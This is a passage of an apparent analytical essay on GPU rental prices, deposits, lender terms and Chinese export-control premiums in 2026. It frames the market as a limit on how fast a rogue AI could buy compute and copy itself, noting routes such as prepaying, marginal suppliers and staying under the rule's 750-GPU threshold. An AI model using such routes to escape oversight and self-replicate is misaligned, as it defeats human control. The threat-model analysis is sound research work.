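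Two indices can also reach almost the same price after moving very differently. By late May, Ornn's H100 index had climbed to about $3.20 and fallen back to $2.63, while Silicon Data's had risen gently to $2.64. Silicon Data's head of research said he saw no "dramatic swings". The guide, which favours Silicon Data, suggests that Ornn's index covers a narrower part of the market. But Ornn uses only completed deals, according to Chowdhry, so the spike may reflect what some customers paid when they needed GPUs that week.

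| H100 measure | Date in 2026 | Price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | April | $2.10–2.70 |
| CCIR, three grades of provider | 26 April | $2.69, $3.59, $6.52 |
| Ornn, completed rentals | Late May | $2.63 |
| Silicon Data, neoclouds and marketplaces | Late May | $2.64 |
| EconoTimes, completed neocloud rentals | 16 October | $2.74 |
| EconoTimes, median advertised rate | 12–18 October | $3.53 |
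| EconoTimes, implied price | 28 November | $2.95 |

The size of the price increase also depends on the starting date. According to Tunguz, a venture capitalist who also used Ornn's data, the B200's price rose 114% in about six weeks, from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. Andreessen Horowitz found a rise of only 120% over roughly ten months. Both can be right only if the price was higher in January than in early March, or hardly rose between April and October.

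Some evidence suggests that the price fell first. In a post from around April, Tunguz (2026) put the Blackwell price at $2.75 two months earlier. If that figure comes from the same data, the price dropped by about 16% in February, just as one-year H100 contracts were getting more expensive. Short rentals are mostly leftover capacity, so a few sellers discounting spare machines could have pulled the average down while big buyers were signing contracts. This explanation is a guess, and the two figures may not be comparable.

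In July, CF Benchmarks said it was starting another index because there was no widely accepted reference price. The disagreement over prices matters for the money view, since a copy of an AI that earned $25 an hour on eight GPUs would have made a small profit at $2.74 per GPU-hour and a loss at $3.53.

### Longer contracts and larger deposits

Renting GPUs became harder than the hourly price suggests. The Wall Street Journal reported that cloud companies that used to rent clusters without a long commitment now wanted multi-year contracts, often with as much as 30% of the cost paid upfront. Evan Conrad, who runs the GPU marketplace SF Compute, compared this to a landlord suddenly wanting a five-year lease and a year's rent in advance.

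CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three, according to Tunguz. Some of the largest neoclouds stopped renting single nodes. Longport's *算力 "阶级森严*, relaying a report by The Information, says that Microsoft began asking customers who wanted Blackwell chips to rent at least 1,000 for at least a year. At Tunguz's price of $4.08 an hour per chip, that would cost about $36 million.

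The formula C = min(M/p, Q) leaves out minimum orders. A buyer with $1 million a month could pay for 336 GPUs at $4.08 an hour but would get none from Microsoft, whose minimum order is 1,000. The buyer would need about three times as much money to place an order. Money and access are hard to separate here, because the seller sets the minimum but the buyer needs money to meet it.

Sellers could also choose their customers. Futurum's *CoreWeave Q2 FY 2026* reports that CoreWeave had several customers wanting each GPU it brought online, and that it expected profit margins on new contracts to be five to ten percentage points higher. Microsoft tracked how much its pay-as-you-go customers used their GPUs and could withdraw access after a few idle hours. This rule would have caused little trouble for a rogue AI running copies around the clock, but one renting GPUs to hold in reserve could have lost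 them.

The image-generation start-up Krea ran into these terms when it wanted more servers. Some cloud companies' sales staff were unreachable at first, then came back with much higher prices and a three-year minimum. Krea eventually leased several hundred Blackwell chips for 32% more than it had paid before (Digital Today). That Krea got the chips supports the money view. But it was an existing customer with a business the sellers could look up, and the 32% reflects the rise in prices, so it doesn't show how much extra an unknown buyer would have paid.

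In 2025, another start-up, backed by the investment firm Y Combinator, needed 120 GPUs for a two-month training run and couldn't find a suitable contract. At $2.35 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost only about $412,000. Other evidence suggests that clusters of that size were easy to rent at the time, so it's unclear why this start-up couldn't find one. In response, Y Combinator opened a cluster for its own start-ups in July 2026.

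Other venture capital firms did the same, or offered to guarantee their companies' contracts. At Radical Ventures, a team that tracks available GPUs tells suppliers about start-ups before the firm has decided to invest, so that there will be capacity if the start-ups need it. A buyer without investors would not get this kind of help.

Some start-ups that couldn't get terms like these signed with providers that had weak infrastructure or poor security, according to the Journal. SF Compute's staff looked for GPUs in places most buyers wouldn't, and found one set of servers in what appeared to be a converted chicken coop. Arcee, which develops open models, had secured capital and computing capacity from a partner, but the deal collapsed when the partner's data centre was late. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the AI company Cohere, said that suppliers had announced many projects and then cancelled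 them or built much less.

A rogue AI might well find a marginal supplier easier to deal with than CoreWeave, since such a supplier has fewer good customers to choose from. But the AI would be taking a bigger risk with its money. If it had paid a 30% deposit on a three-year contract with a data centre that was running late, it would have no GPUs and no savings, and it couldn't easily sue to get the deposit back.

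### Why lenders care who the customer is

As in 2023, neoclouds' terms depended partly on their lenders. In August CoreWeave raised $2.6 billion with a loan of about five years, although the customer contracts behind it average about three. Its earlier loans had generally relied on contracts that lasted as long as the debt. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) explains that the lenders charged more because they now bear the risk that customers leave and nobody else will pay as much.

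CoreWeave said the loan would let it offer the shorter contracts that corporate customers prefer, and that it could charge more for them. This was good for small buyers, because some lenders would finance shorter commitments at a price.

Credit then tightened. SGGP's *Ngân hàng dè dặt với các khoản vay*, a Vietnamese summary of reports by Bloomberg and The Information, says that Société Générale and two large Japanese banks had become more cautious about lending for data centres. Some of CoreWeave's bonds fell far enough in October to yield about 15%. Nebius failed to complete a bond sale in September and instead took a $3.5 billion secured loan from Citigroup. South Korean banks were still struggling to value GPUs as collateral. NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* reports that private lenders, who had been the keenest to finance chips, were also pulling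 back in late November after new American restrictions on Chinese tenants.

Tighter lending raises the prepayment a seller needs from an unknown buyer. It also leads neoclouds to build fewer clusters, so the queue gets longer for everyone.

But tight credit also makes cash more valuable to the seller. Suppose a neocloud has to borrow $370,000, the 2023 price of an eight-GPU H100 server, at 15% a year. The first year's interest is $55,500, or 79 cents per GPU-hour if the server is never idle. At 10% it would be 53 cents. A customer who pays for the server in advance saves the seller that interest, so a seller who cared only about money should find a stranger with cash more attractive than before credit tightened.

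### A buyer with cash but no record

In October 2025, a one-year contract for 64 H100s at $1.70 per GPU-hour cost $953,000, with 25% ($238,000) due upfront. A year later, a three-year contract at $2.74 would have cost $4.6 million, with 30% ($1.4 million) due upfront. The hourly price rose by 61%, but the deposit rose almost sixfold, mostly because the contract was longer.

The buyer with $1 million a month and no savings would earn $1.4 million in about six weeks. A cluster that used all of the buyer's income would have about 500 GPUs, and the buyer would need to save for nearly 11 months to pay the deposit. Money is still the limit, but monthly income is a poor guide to that limit.

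A guarantor is harder to replace with money. The Journal reports that providers sometimes require start-ups to find someone who will cover their payments if they can't. An ordinary start-up can ask its investors, but a rogue AI presumably has nobody to ask. A seller also could not easily sue it for unpaid rent, which is the kind of risk that deposits and guarantors protect against.

A new buyer could remove the credit risk by paying for all three years in advance. For 64 GPUs, the $1 million buyer could save enough in less than five months. Nobody seems to have published evidence on whether sellers accepted such offers from strangers in 2026, which is the evidence that would help most here. Access was the constraint if sellers preferred a familiar customer who paid monthly, but not if a stranger could make up for lacking a guarantor by paying in advance.

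The growth model can show the effects of the higher price, the deposit and the wait on the same scale. The table is for a copy that earns $100 an hour on eight H100s, and it uses a 150-day wait because in March buyers had booked new capacity five or six months ahead.

| Conditions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| $1.70 per GPU-hour, one month's rent in advance, no wait | 3 days |
| $2.74, one month's rent in advance, no wait | 6 days |
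| $2.74, three-year contract with 30% upfront, no wait | 64 days |
| $2.74, three-year contract with 30% upfront, 150-day wait | 137 days |

The higher price adds only about three days, because the copy earns several times its rent. The deposit adds 58 days, and the wait adds another 73.

Doubling the copy's earnings to $200 an hour would cut the doubling time from 64 days to 28 if there were no wait, but only from 137 days to 90 if there were one. Higher earnings would therefore shorten the delay from a large deposit more than the delay from a queue.

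A buyer with enough money could avoid some of the wait. In March customers were competing to pay $14 per GPU-hour for B200 servers on Amazon's spot market, where prices follow demand. At that price $1 million a month buys only about 97 GPUs, and a copy of the AI earning $100 an hour on eight of them would lose $12 an hour. But even in that month, the worst of the shortage, Amazon rationed these servers by price, so anyone who bid enough had a chance of getting one.

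### GPUs that stayed on public sale

SemiAnalysis still listed on-demand H100s as sold out in April, and wrote that on-demand capacity had sold out for every type of GPU. Other evidence suggests that some GPUs were always available somewhere. CCIR was publishing rates from 25 providers in late April. Runpod, a specialist in flexible rentals, said in 2026 that it was bringing thousands of GPUs online, but warned customers not to rely on the spot market for important work. The marketplace Shadeform claimed to offer thousands of GPUs from more than 30 cloud companies, according to *GPU clouds everywhere are sold out*, Cerebral Valley's interview with Shadeform's chief executive. Runpod and Shadeform were both advertising their own services.

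By the end of the year, listings were plentiful. On 3 December Unit Price Index's *Cloud GPU Rental Live* page, which earns commission from some sellers, showed 82 offers from companies including Runpod, Vast.ai and Crusoe. Of these, 32 were under a heading for H100s, H200s and other GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. The page showed 24 offers at least 20% below their usual price over the past 90 days, which fits the other signs that the shortage was easing in November. AIMultiple (2026) found that spot machines with recent GPUs cost about 46% less than on-demand ones. A seller with no spare machines would have little reason to offer such a discount.

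A listing doesn't prove that a machine is free, though, because a posted price can stay up when every GPU is busy. It also doesn't show how many GPUs are on offer. If each of the 82 offers stood for one eight-GPU server, the total would be 656 GPUs, enough for 82 copies in the growth model. That would support Richard Ngo's view of rogue AIs living at the margins. If each offer stood for 100 such servers, the total would be 65,600 GPUs, which would be a serious problem.

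Price indices can't show how much compute a new buyer could get, though S&P Global Energy's separate prices for on-demand and interruptible rentals should at least show whether the gap between them narrows as spare capacity disappears. A better measure would be a daily record of ordinary requests for one, eight and 64 GPUs at a fixed set of providers, including whether each succeeded and how long it took. Marketplaces could also report how many GPU-hours they sold each month to first-time customers. The March 2026 figure would show how much compute newcomers willing to pay the asking price could get at the worst point of the shortage.

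## What exclusion costs a buyer with money: Chinese firms and Nvidia chips

Unlike the newcomers of 2026, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are known to every seller and can afford almost any deposit, but the American government bars Nvidia from selling them its best chips. No other buyers with so much money have faced such well-documented restrictions.

American export controls require a licence to ship advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, and to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Until November 2026 the controls covered shipments but not rentals, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy a B300 could legally rent one in Malaysia. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, requires suppliers to get a licence to send chips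 to any data centre that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to a Chinese company. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need one. Nvidia can still sell China some weaker cards, and the H200 under licence.

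### The price of a banned server

In October 2026 a B300 "rack" that cost about $600,000 abroad reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, about 4.7 times as much. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* relays these figures from the Financial Times. "Rack" appears to mean one server with eight GPUs, as it did in an earlier Financial Times report on the B200, which Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* summarises.

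Other news organisations have tracked the same price. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives Reuters' figures, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* gives the Washington Post's. Thubron relays another Financial Times report in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, and Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays the South China Morning Post.

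| When | Price in China | Price in the US or abroad | Ratio | Original report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000–490,000 | About a third lower | 1.5 | Financial Times |
| Late 2025 | About $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | Reuters |
| Mid-2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Financial Times |
| October 2026 | $2.8 million | $600,000 | 4.7 | Financial Times |
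| Late November 2026 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5–6.8 | Washington Post |
| Early December 2026 | $3 million | $770,000–1.2 million | 2.5–3.9 | South China Morning Post |

The ratio is uncertain because American prices vary and most of the Chinese prices come from resellers, who may ask for more than they get. But Chinese prices have clearly risen, with one server going from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to about 22 million a year later. Reuters' sources blamed strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling, which tightened after American authorities prosecuted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March.

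### How to read a premium

GPUs became more expensive everywhere in 2026, so the Chinese price alone would exaggerate the cost of exclusion. Dividing it by the price abroad removes most of the general rise. If the result is k, an excluded buyer pays kp instead of p, and the formula becomes

C = min(M/(kp), Q)

A buyer who can get a server by paying more than the normal price faces a soft limit, though it can still be severe. Suppose the buyer had to pay 4.7 times the October rent of $2.74 per GPU-hour. With $1 million a month, it could rent about 106 H100s instead of 500, and a copy of the AI earning $100 an hour on eight of them would lose about $3 an hour. At 1.5 times the October rent, with one month's rent paid in advance, the same copy would still double about every ten days, compared with every six at the October rent.

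Even when any one buyer can get a server by paying more, higher prices may not increase the total number available. If smugglers can bring in 1,000 servers a month and 3,000 buyers each want one at the American price, the price rises until 2,000 of them give up. Any of those 2,000 could have had a server by paying more, but another buyer would then have gone without. By April 2026 some Chinese companies could no longer afford to buy and were looking for rentals instead.

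If smugglers could easily bring in more servers, competition among them would keep the premium near the level needed to cover their costs and risks. A premium that quadruples in a year suggests that higher prices brought in few extra servers.

Some of the premium comes from Chinese policy. Beijing has held up imports of the H200, a legal substitute for smuggled B300s. About 600,000 H200s were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. But Beijing has also told state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips, according to PC Gamer's *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*. This reduces demand for smuggled B300s.

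### Renting instead of buying

Renters paid a much smaller premium than buyers. In April the rent for a B300 server in China reached 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, which is about $27,000, or $4.65 per GPU-hour. Short rentals of the older B200 cost $4.95 at the time, on Tunguz's figures. The comparison is rough because the contracts and chips differ, but it shows no sign of the 80% premium that buyers paid that month. One reason may be that many owners had bought their servers at the 2025 price of 4 million yuan and would recover that in 21 months at this rent.

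Chinese companies could also rent abroad, on a very large scale:

- Tencent signed contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with the Japanese neocloud Datasection for access to B200s, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese AI Giants skirt export ban with GPU rentals* (2025).
- Tencent also has a deal with Oracle for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, as Tom's Hardware reports.
- The start-up INF rented about 2,300 Blackwell GPUs in Indonesia, according to Tom's Hardware.

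Nvidia did not publicly object to the practice. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China's ByteDance* quotes its spokesperson as saying that the export rules allow such clouds "by design". Size and credit mattered more than nationality in this period, when a start-up like Krea, which no rule excluded, struggled to lease several hundred Blackwell chips while Tencent could lease 100,000.

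CNBC reported in November that Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, had discussed renting 8,000 or more Blackwell GPUs in Europe. One of CNBC's four sources said Moonshot was asked to pay 30–50% more upfront than a non-Chinese customer, according to Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026). None of the sources said the company had closed a deal, and neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to CNBC.

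Neoclouds and their lenders wanted the extra money as a hedge because they feared that Washington would ban such rentals before the contract ended, as it largely did two weeks later. A larger deposit does not necessarily raise the total price, but the buyer needs more money at the start. If the ordinary deposit were 30% of a three-year contract at $4.08 per GPU-hour, 8,000 GPUs would require $257 million on signing, and Moonshot would have needed another $77–129 million. In the growth model, a copy that doubled every 64 days on a three-year contract would take 83 to 96 days to double if it had to pay Moonshot's larger deposit.

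### A cap that money cannot raise

The Financial Times also reported in November that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers. Its sources said that Nvidia's sales and regional teams had been giving this instruction verbally since the summer, and that it applied worldwide but only to new contracts. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied this to the news agency AFP (Yeni Şafak, *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*), and Reuters could not immediately verify it (The Standard, *Nvidia orders data centre clients to reduce China exposure, FT reports*, 2026).

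If the report is right, each seller's limit on Chinese customers depends on its other customers. A neocloud that rents N GPUs to non-Chinese firms can rent at most

Q = (49/51) × N

to Chinese ones. With 5,100 GPUs rented elsewhere it could offer Chinese firms 4,900, and a higher Chinese bid would not add one more. It would have to find another non-Chinese customer first, which should be easy in a shortage and hard in a glut. A Singapore company told the Financial Times that it was already difficult to find enough of them outside the United States.

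Sellers have a strong reason to comply, because Nvidia decides whether they get more chips. Nvidia has cut the number of approved Asian buyers by more than half this year, according to TechRadar.

### What Chinese firms could not get

Money did not relieve some shortages. Chinese companies had ordered about 6 million RTX Pro 5500s, a card Nvidia may legally sell them, for about $70 billion. They expected to receive only tens of thousands in the next four months, or about 1% of their orders, according to The Standard's *Nvidia China clients to get 1pc of ordered RTX chips*. Nvidia could reportedly make about 3 million of the cards in 2027. Export controls contributed indirectly to the shortage by pushing companies that wanted B300s towards this weaker card. Some orders were probably also inflated, as H100 orders were in 2023.

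Access to the H200 depended more on official approval than on price. Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China in August but still forecast no data-centre revenue there (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*). B300s were also hard to find at any price. One Shenzhen reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300s had "long been out of stock" to buy or rent through his channels, and two resellers described waits of several weeks or more.

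Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July to save compute for its existing users, according to UA.News' *Moonshot AI sought access to Nvidia Blackwell chips in Europe*. In the same month it released Kimi K3, which it said had narrowed the gap with Anthropic and OpenAI. The shortage therefore limited its sales more visibly than its research. It is harder to establish whether a lack of chips delayed any particular model, since companies rarely announce missed deadlines.

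The November rule had a larger effect on quantity. Within about a week, Nvidia stopped its manufacturing partners from shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*, which carries a Financial Times report. Nvidia declined to comment. Some banks stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project that was to supply ByteDance. Cloud companies didn't know how to apply for the new licences, and offering them higher rent would not have helped. It is too early to tell whether this is a lasting limit or a few months of confusion.

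### How far a rogue AI resembles a Chinese company

Some Chinese companies have borrowed against Nvidia chips that American law forbade shipping to China without a licence. One firm pledged a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs in Shanghai as security for a loan of 96 million yuan (about $13 million), according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Another borrowed 90 million yuan against its equipment from a leasing company owned by a local government agency. A rogue AI, with no legal identity, would probably have to pay cash, so in this respect the premium Chinese firms pay understates what exclusion would cost it.

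The Chinese price of a B300 server overstates the cost in another way, because it is the price of having the hardware inside China. An AI that only needs somewhere to run has no reason to pay it. It also could not easily use a smuggled server, which comes without Nvidia's support and needs a building and engineers. Moonshot's rental terms are therefore a better guide to the AI's costs than the $2.8 million server price.

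Sellers would also probably be less willing to deal with a rogue AI than with Chinese firms. Chinese firms were the biggest clients of data centres in South-East Asia, and Nvidia argued publicly for serving them. Few companies would openly defend renting to a known rogue AI, and governments would presumably press harder to stop it. But some sellers would still do business with one. A trader in China told the Washington Post that his customers included people from Russia and Iran, which are also under American controls.

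All of this assumes that sellers know who the customer is. Under the November rule, suppliers must check who owns a data centre's customers, and are presumed to know of a prohibited use if the data centre withholds that information, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A customer with no real owner might fail a check designed to find Chinese owners. But the rule applies only above a threshold of about 750 H100s. A buyer with $1 million a month could rent about 500, so the rule would not restrict the rental even if the buyer were Chinese.

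A rogue AI that sellers mistook for an ordinary start-up would not pay the higher prices that excluded buyers face, and might benefit from the controls on others. After the November rule, operators in South-East Asia began looking for new customers for B300s they had meant for Chinese firms, according to Freedom Bunker. By early December, the American rent for a B300 had fallen about 7% since October, to $7.19 an hour, while one reseller said Chinese rents had risen nearly 10% since mid-November.

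## How the answer changes with the amount of compute sought

For a buyer that no seller knows, a bigger order for GPUs is generally harder to fill, because it costs more, fewer companies can supply it and the wait is longer. But size does not always make an order harder to fill. Tencent has a deal for 100,000 GPUs in South-East Asia, while a start-up backed by Y Combinator could not find a suitable contract for 120.

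The table compares five amounts of compute at SemiAnalysis' prices for a one-year H100 contract in October 2025 ($1.70 per GPU-hour) and a year later (about $2.72).

| GPUs | Monthly rent at $1.70 | Monthly rent at $2.72 | Usual seller and contract | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | $9,900 | $15,900 | Neocloud or marketplace, by the hour | Run four copies of a mid-sized open-weight model |
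| 64 | $79,000 | $127,000 | Neocloud, from weeks to a year | Run 32 such copies, or adapt a published model |
| 1,000 | $1.24 million | $1.99 million | Neocloud or hyperscaler, one to three years | Train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 in a few months |
| 10,000 | $12.4 million | $19.9 million | One of a few large clouds, three to five years | Train a model on the scale of GPT-4 |
| 100,000 | $124 million | $199 million | A four- to five-year lease, or the buyer's own data centre | Train a model on the scale of Grok 3 |

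Few buyers would pay exactly these amounts. Someone renting eight GPUs by the hour usually pays more than the one-year rate, and the biggest buyers mostly want newer chips, which cost several times as much as an H100.

### Eight to 64 GPUs

Some useful models need very little hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reports experiments in which a Qwen model with 122 billion parameters ran on two H100s, which together cost $5–8 an hour to rent. Qwen models with 27 and 35 billion parameters each ran on a single A100, at $1–2 an hour. Running one copy continuously for a month would therefore cost $3,650–5,840 for the larger model and $730–1,460 for either smaller one. The blogging agent that Qu and colleagues described earned about $1.19 an hour, so it could have paid for an A100 at the low end of the hourly price range.

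The two smaller models are also close to fitting on a high-end gaming card. An AI that needed only one of those models would not depend on the rental market.

Larger open-weight models need more than one server. The weights of the 122-billion-parameter model take up about 119 gigabytes, or roughly one byte per parameter. At that ratio, the weights of a 650-billion-parameter model would take up nearly all of the 640 gigabytes of memory in an eight-GPU H100 server, leaving no room to run the model. A trillion-parameter model would need two servers.

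In RepliBench, a set of UK AISI tests from 2025, models could rent machines but failed identity checks. One of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But the tests scored each skill separately, and no model had to complete the whole sequence.

Waiting works differently for eight GPUs than for larger amounts. A customer who wants one server by the hour either finds a free machine or tries again later, rather than joining a queue. If the chance of finding one on any given day were 5% (an invented figure), the average wait would be 20 days. That would hardly affect an AI that doubles its copies every few months, but it would badly slow one that could otherwise double them in a week.

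At 64 GPUs, the usual choice is a contract lasting weeks or months. SemiAnalysis struggled to find a cluster of this size in March 2026, when half the providers it asked had nothing available. Some supply at this size comes from other customers, and SemiAnalysis had heard of renters who divided up their clusters and sublet the pieces. By late November, some AI companies were eager to pass on capacity they had already leased, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese-language summary of a report by The Information. At an event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of attendees wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

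Sixty-four GPUs provide substantial capacity for running models but little for training them. Epoch AI calculates that 1,000 H100s working for two months at 30% of their full speed can do about 10^24 operations, the same order of magnitude as the training of DeepSeek-V3. The same job would take 64 H100s more than two and a half years, and the resulting model would be badly out of date by then.

### How the wait grows with the order

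Epoch AI estimated in 2025 how long AI companies have to wait for compute at different levels of spending. The last column of the table converts the spending into H100s at the 2023 price of about $370,000 for an eight-GPU server, excluding the cost of buildings.

| Spending | What the buyer has to do | Estimated lead time | Rough size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent GPUs | About zero | Up to 2,000 H100s for a year at $1.70 |
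| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy GPUs | Half a year | 650–22,000 H100s |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years | 65,000 H100s |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years | 220,000–650,000 H100s |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years | 650,000 H100s |
| $300 billion | Build a new chip factory | 4–5 years | 6.5 million H100s |

Larger orders take longer to fill because they depend on hardware and buildings that do not exist yet. Someone renting a few GPUs uses machines that are already running. A buyer of tens of thousands has to negotiate and then wait for delivery, which took Meta six months when it added 10,000 A100s to a research cluster. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs often need a new building with its own power supply.

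Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. The table gives a similar figure. From the middle of the buying range (about $170 million) to a new factory, spending rises about 1,700-fold and the lead time grows by four years, or 1.2 years for each tenfold increase in spending. Epoch AI says the effect could be half as large as it estimates. Some builders are also much faster than average. Musk's xAI built its Colossus cluster, with more than 100,000 H100s, in 122 days.

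The estimate of zero wait for rentals applied to a buyers' market. In March 2026 a newcomer wanting to rent a whole cluster faced a wait of five or six months, as long as Epoch AI's estimate for buying. Shortages lengthen the wait for purchases too, as in 2023, when H100 servers took 36 to 52 weeks to arrive.

By late November suppliers were offering faster delivery to clear their stock, according to NOWnews. In under two years, the wait for a rented cluster had risen from about two days to half a year, then fallen part of the way back. Construction times change much more slowly, so market conditions matter most to buyers seeking smaller amounts of compute.

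### A thousand GPUs and the price of not committing

In 2025 a buyer could reserve roughly this much compute at short notice. Google Cloud let customers book up to 1,024 TPUs, its own AI chips, six hours to three days ahead.

A year later, the main requirement was money up front. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026) wrote in July that they knew of only a few neoclouds still offering one-year rentals, and that some of these wanted up to 100% of the contract's value in advance (*Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*). For a one-year rental of 1,000 H100s at $2.72 per GPU-hour, that would be $23.8 million, which the buyer with $1 million a month would need two years to save.

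Nishball and colleagues put the price of renting a newer GB300 for one year at $6.75 an hour, or about $59,000 per GPU. A B300 server cost $500,000–600,000 abroad in late 2026, or $62,500–75,000 per GPU. The two products differ, but the comparison shows how a neocloud could pay for most of a new cluster with one customer's cash. A customer that could afford this might do better to buy the GPUs outright, if it had somewhere to put them.

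Even start-ups with plenty of venture capital couldn't always get the compute they wanted. Nishball and colleagues describe start-ups that wanted large clusters for short periods but accepted bigger prepayments, longer contracts, fewer GPUs, a different kind of GPU, or distant start dates. Companies that run models for others refused to sign contracts longer than a year, preferring to go without.

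These reports are partial evidence that a buyer with no record could make up for it by paying in advance. Sellers that asked for the full amount up front were evidently willing to accept prepayment in place of good credit. But the customers were known companies with investors, and nobody has published a case of a complete stranger getting 1,000 GPUs this way.

Short rentals were scarce partly because of how neoclouds borrow. Lenders wanted a five-year contract with a hyperscaler, or a hyperscaler's guarantee, before they would finance a cluster. Nvidia has started to offer its own guarantee instead, which lasts about six years. If the neocloud can't find other customers, Nvidia promises to rent the capacity at a preset price. In return, it takes a share of any rent above that price.

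In Nishball and colleagues' example, a customer pays a neocloud $6.75 an hour, and Nvidia guarantees the neocloud $3.68. Nvidia takes 40% of the $3.07 difference, or $1.23, and the neocloud keeps $5.52.

With this guarantee, the lender relies mainly on Nvidia's credit rating, so the tenant's matters much less. That removes one of the main reasons for turning away an unknown customer. If the scheme grows, unknown customers should find it easier to rent compute at this scale, although Nvidia could still influence whom a neocloud serves. Nishball and colleagues work for a firm that sells advice to lenders in this market, so they have some interest in its growth.

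Orders of this size could also be filled quickly during the shortage. Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting firm, recorded the lease of 128 eight-GPU H200 servers (1,024 GPUs) in China on 16 October 2026, with delivery in about 20 days. The rent was 127,000 yuan a month per server, or about $3.25 per GPU-hour. The listing does not identify the tenant, and the quick delivery may mean the supplier already knew the customer.

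Longer leases were slightly cheaper. In Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, one provider asked 84,000 yuan a month per H100 server for a five-year lease of 128 servers, against 87,000 for a one-year lease elsewhere. A 3% saving gives a buyer little reason to commit to five years if it doesn't expect to need the servers that long.

### Ten thousand and a hundred thousand

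Earning enough money becomes difficult at 10,000 GPUs. The monthly rent of $19.9 million is about four times Rohlf's figure for an average ransomware payment. A three-year contract at $2.72 per GPU-hour would cost $715 million, with a 30% deposit of $214 million. Buying the GPUs would cost about $460 million and would also require a building that could supply nearly 13 megawatts, not counting cooling.

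Few sellers can run a cluster of this size reliably, and there is little evidence that any of them would rent one to an unknown company. Even ordinary AI companies tend to stop renting at about this scale. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 20,000 of its own GPUs, although OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 A100s belonging to Microsoft. An H100 is roughly two to three times as fast as an A100, so 10,000 H100s would be comparable to the GPT-4 cluster. An AI that obtained such a cluster could now train a better model than GPT-4, because training methods have improved, but it would still have far less compute than the leading laboratories.

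A buyer who wants 100,000 GPUs usually needs someone to build new infrastructure. xAI tried to work with Oracle to train Grok 3, but acquired its own machines to go faster. At the 2023 server price, 100,000 GPUs alone would cost about $4.6 billion, and they would draw more than 125 megawatts.

The exception is a large cluster that already exists and whose owner wants a tenant. For example, SpaceX has offered 50,000 H200s for early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, or $183 million a month. A buyer with that income could get half the compute at this level within months, if SpaceX accepted them as a customer.

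### Anthropic's money and Anthropic's machines

Anthropic is a good test of whether money and access are separate limits when seeking the largest amounts of compute, because it raised a great deal of money and still ran short.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) follows the financing. In November 2025 Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue and announced a $50 billion plan for American computing infrastructure. Investors have since lent nearly that much in support of it:

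- About $34.5 billion pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the loans.
- About $15.2 billion pays for five data centres. The cloud company Fluidstack rents them from their developers and supplies the capacity to Anthropic.

Other companies carry part of the risk. Broadcom, which gains business when more TPUs go into use, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the first group of loans if Anthropic stops paying. Google gives similar support if Fluidstack stops paying its rent.

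Investors also lent $4.5 billion towards the TPUs without Broadcom's guarantee. They charged 8.5% a year, compared with 5.75% on the largest guaranteed portion. Epoch AI treats the gap of 2.75 percentage points as the most the guarantee could be worth, because guaranteed lenders also get their money back first. Anthropic could therefore borrow without a guarantor, but at a higher rate. A rogue AI could not count on the same terms, since those lenders could study Anthropic's revenue and take the company to court.

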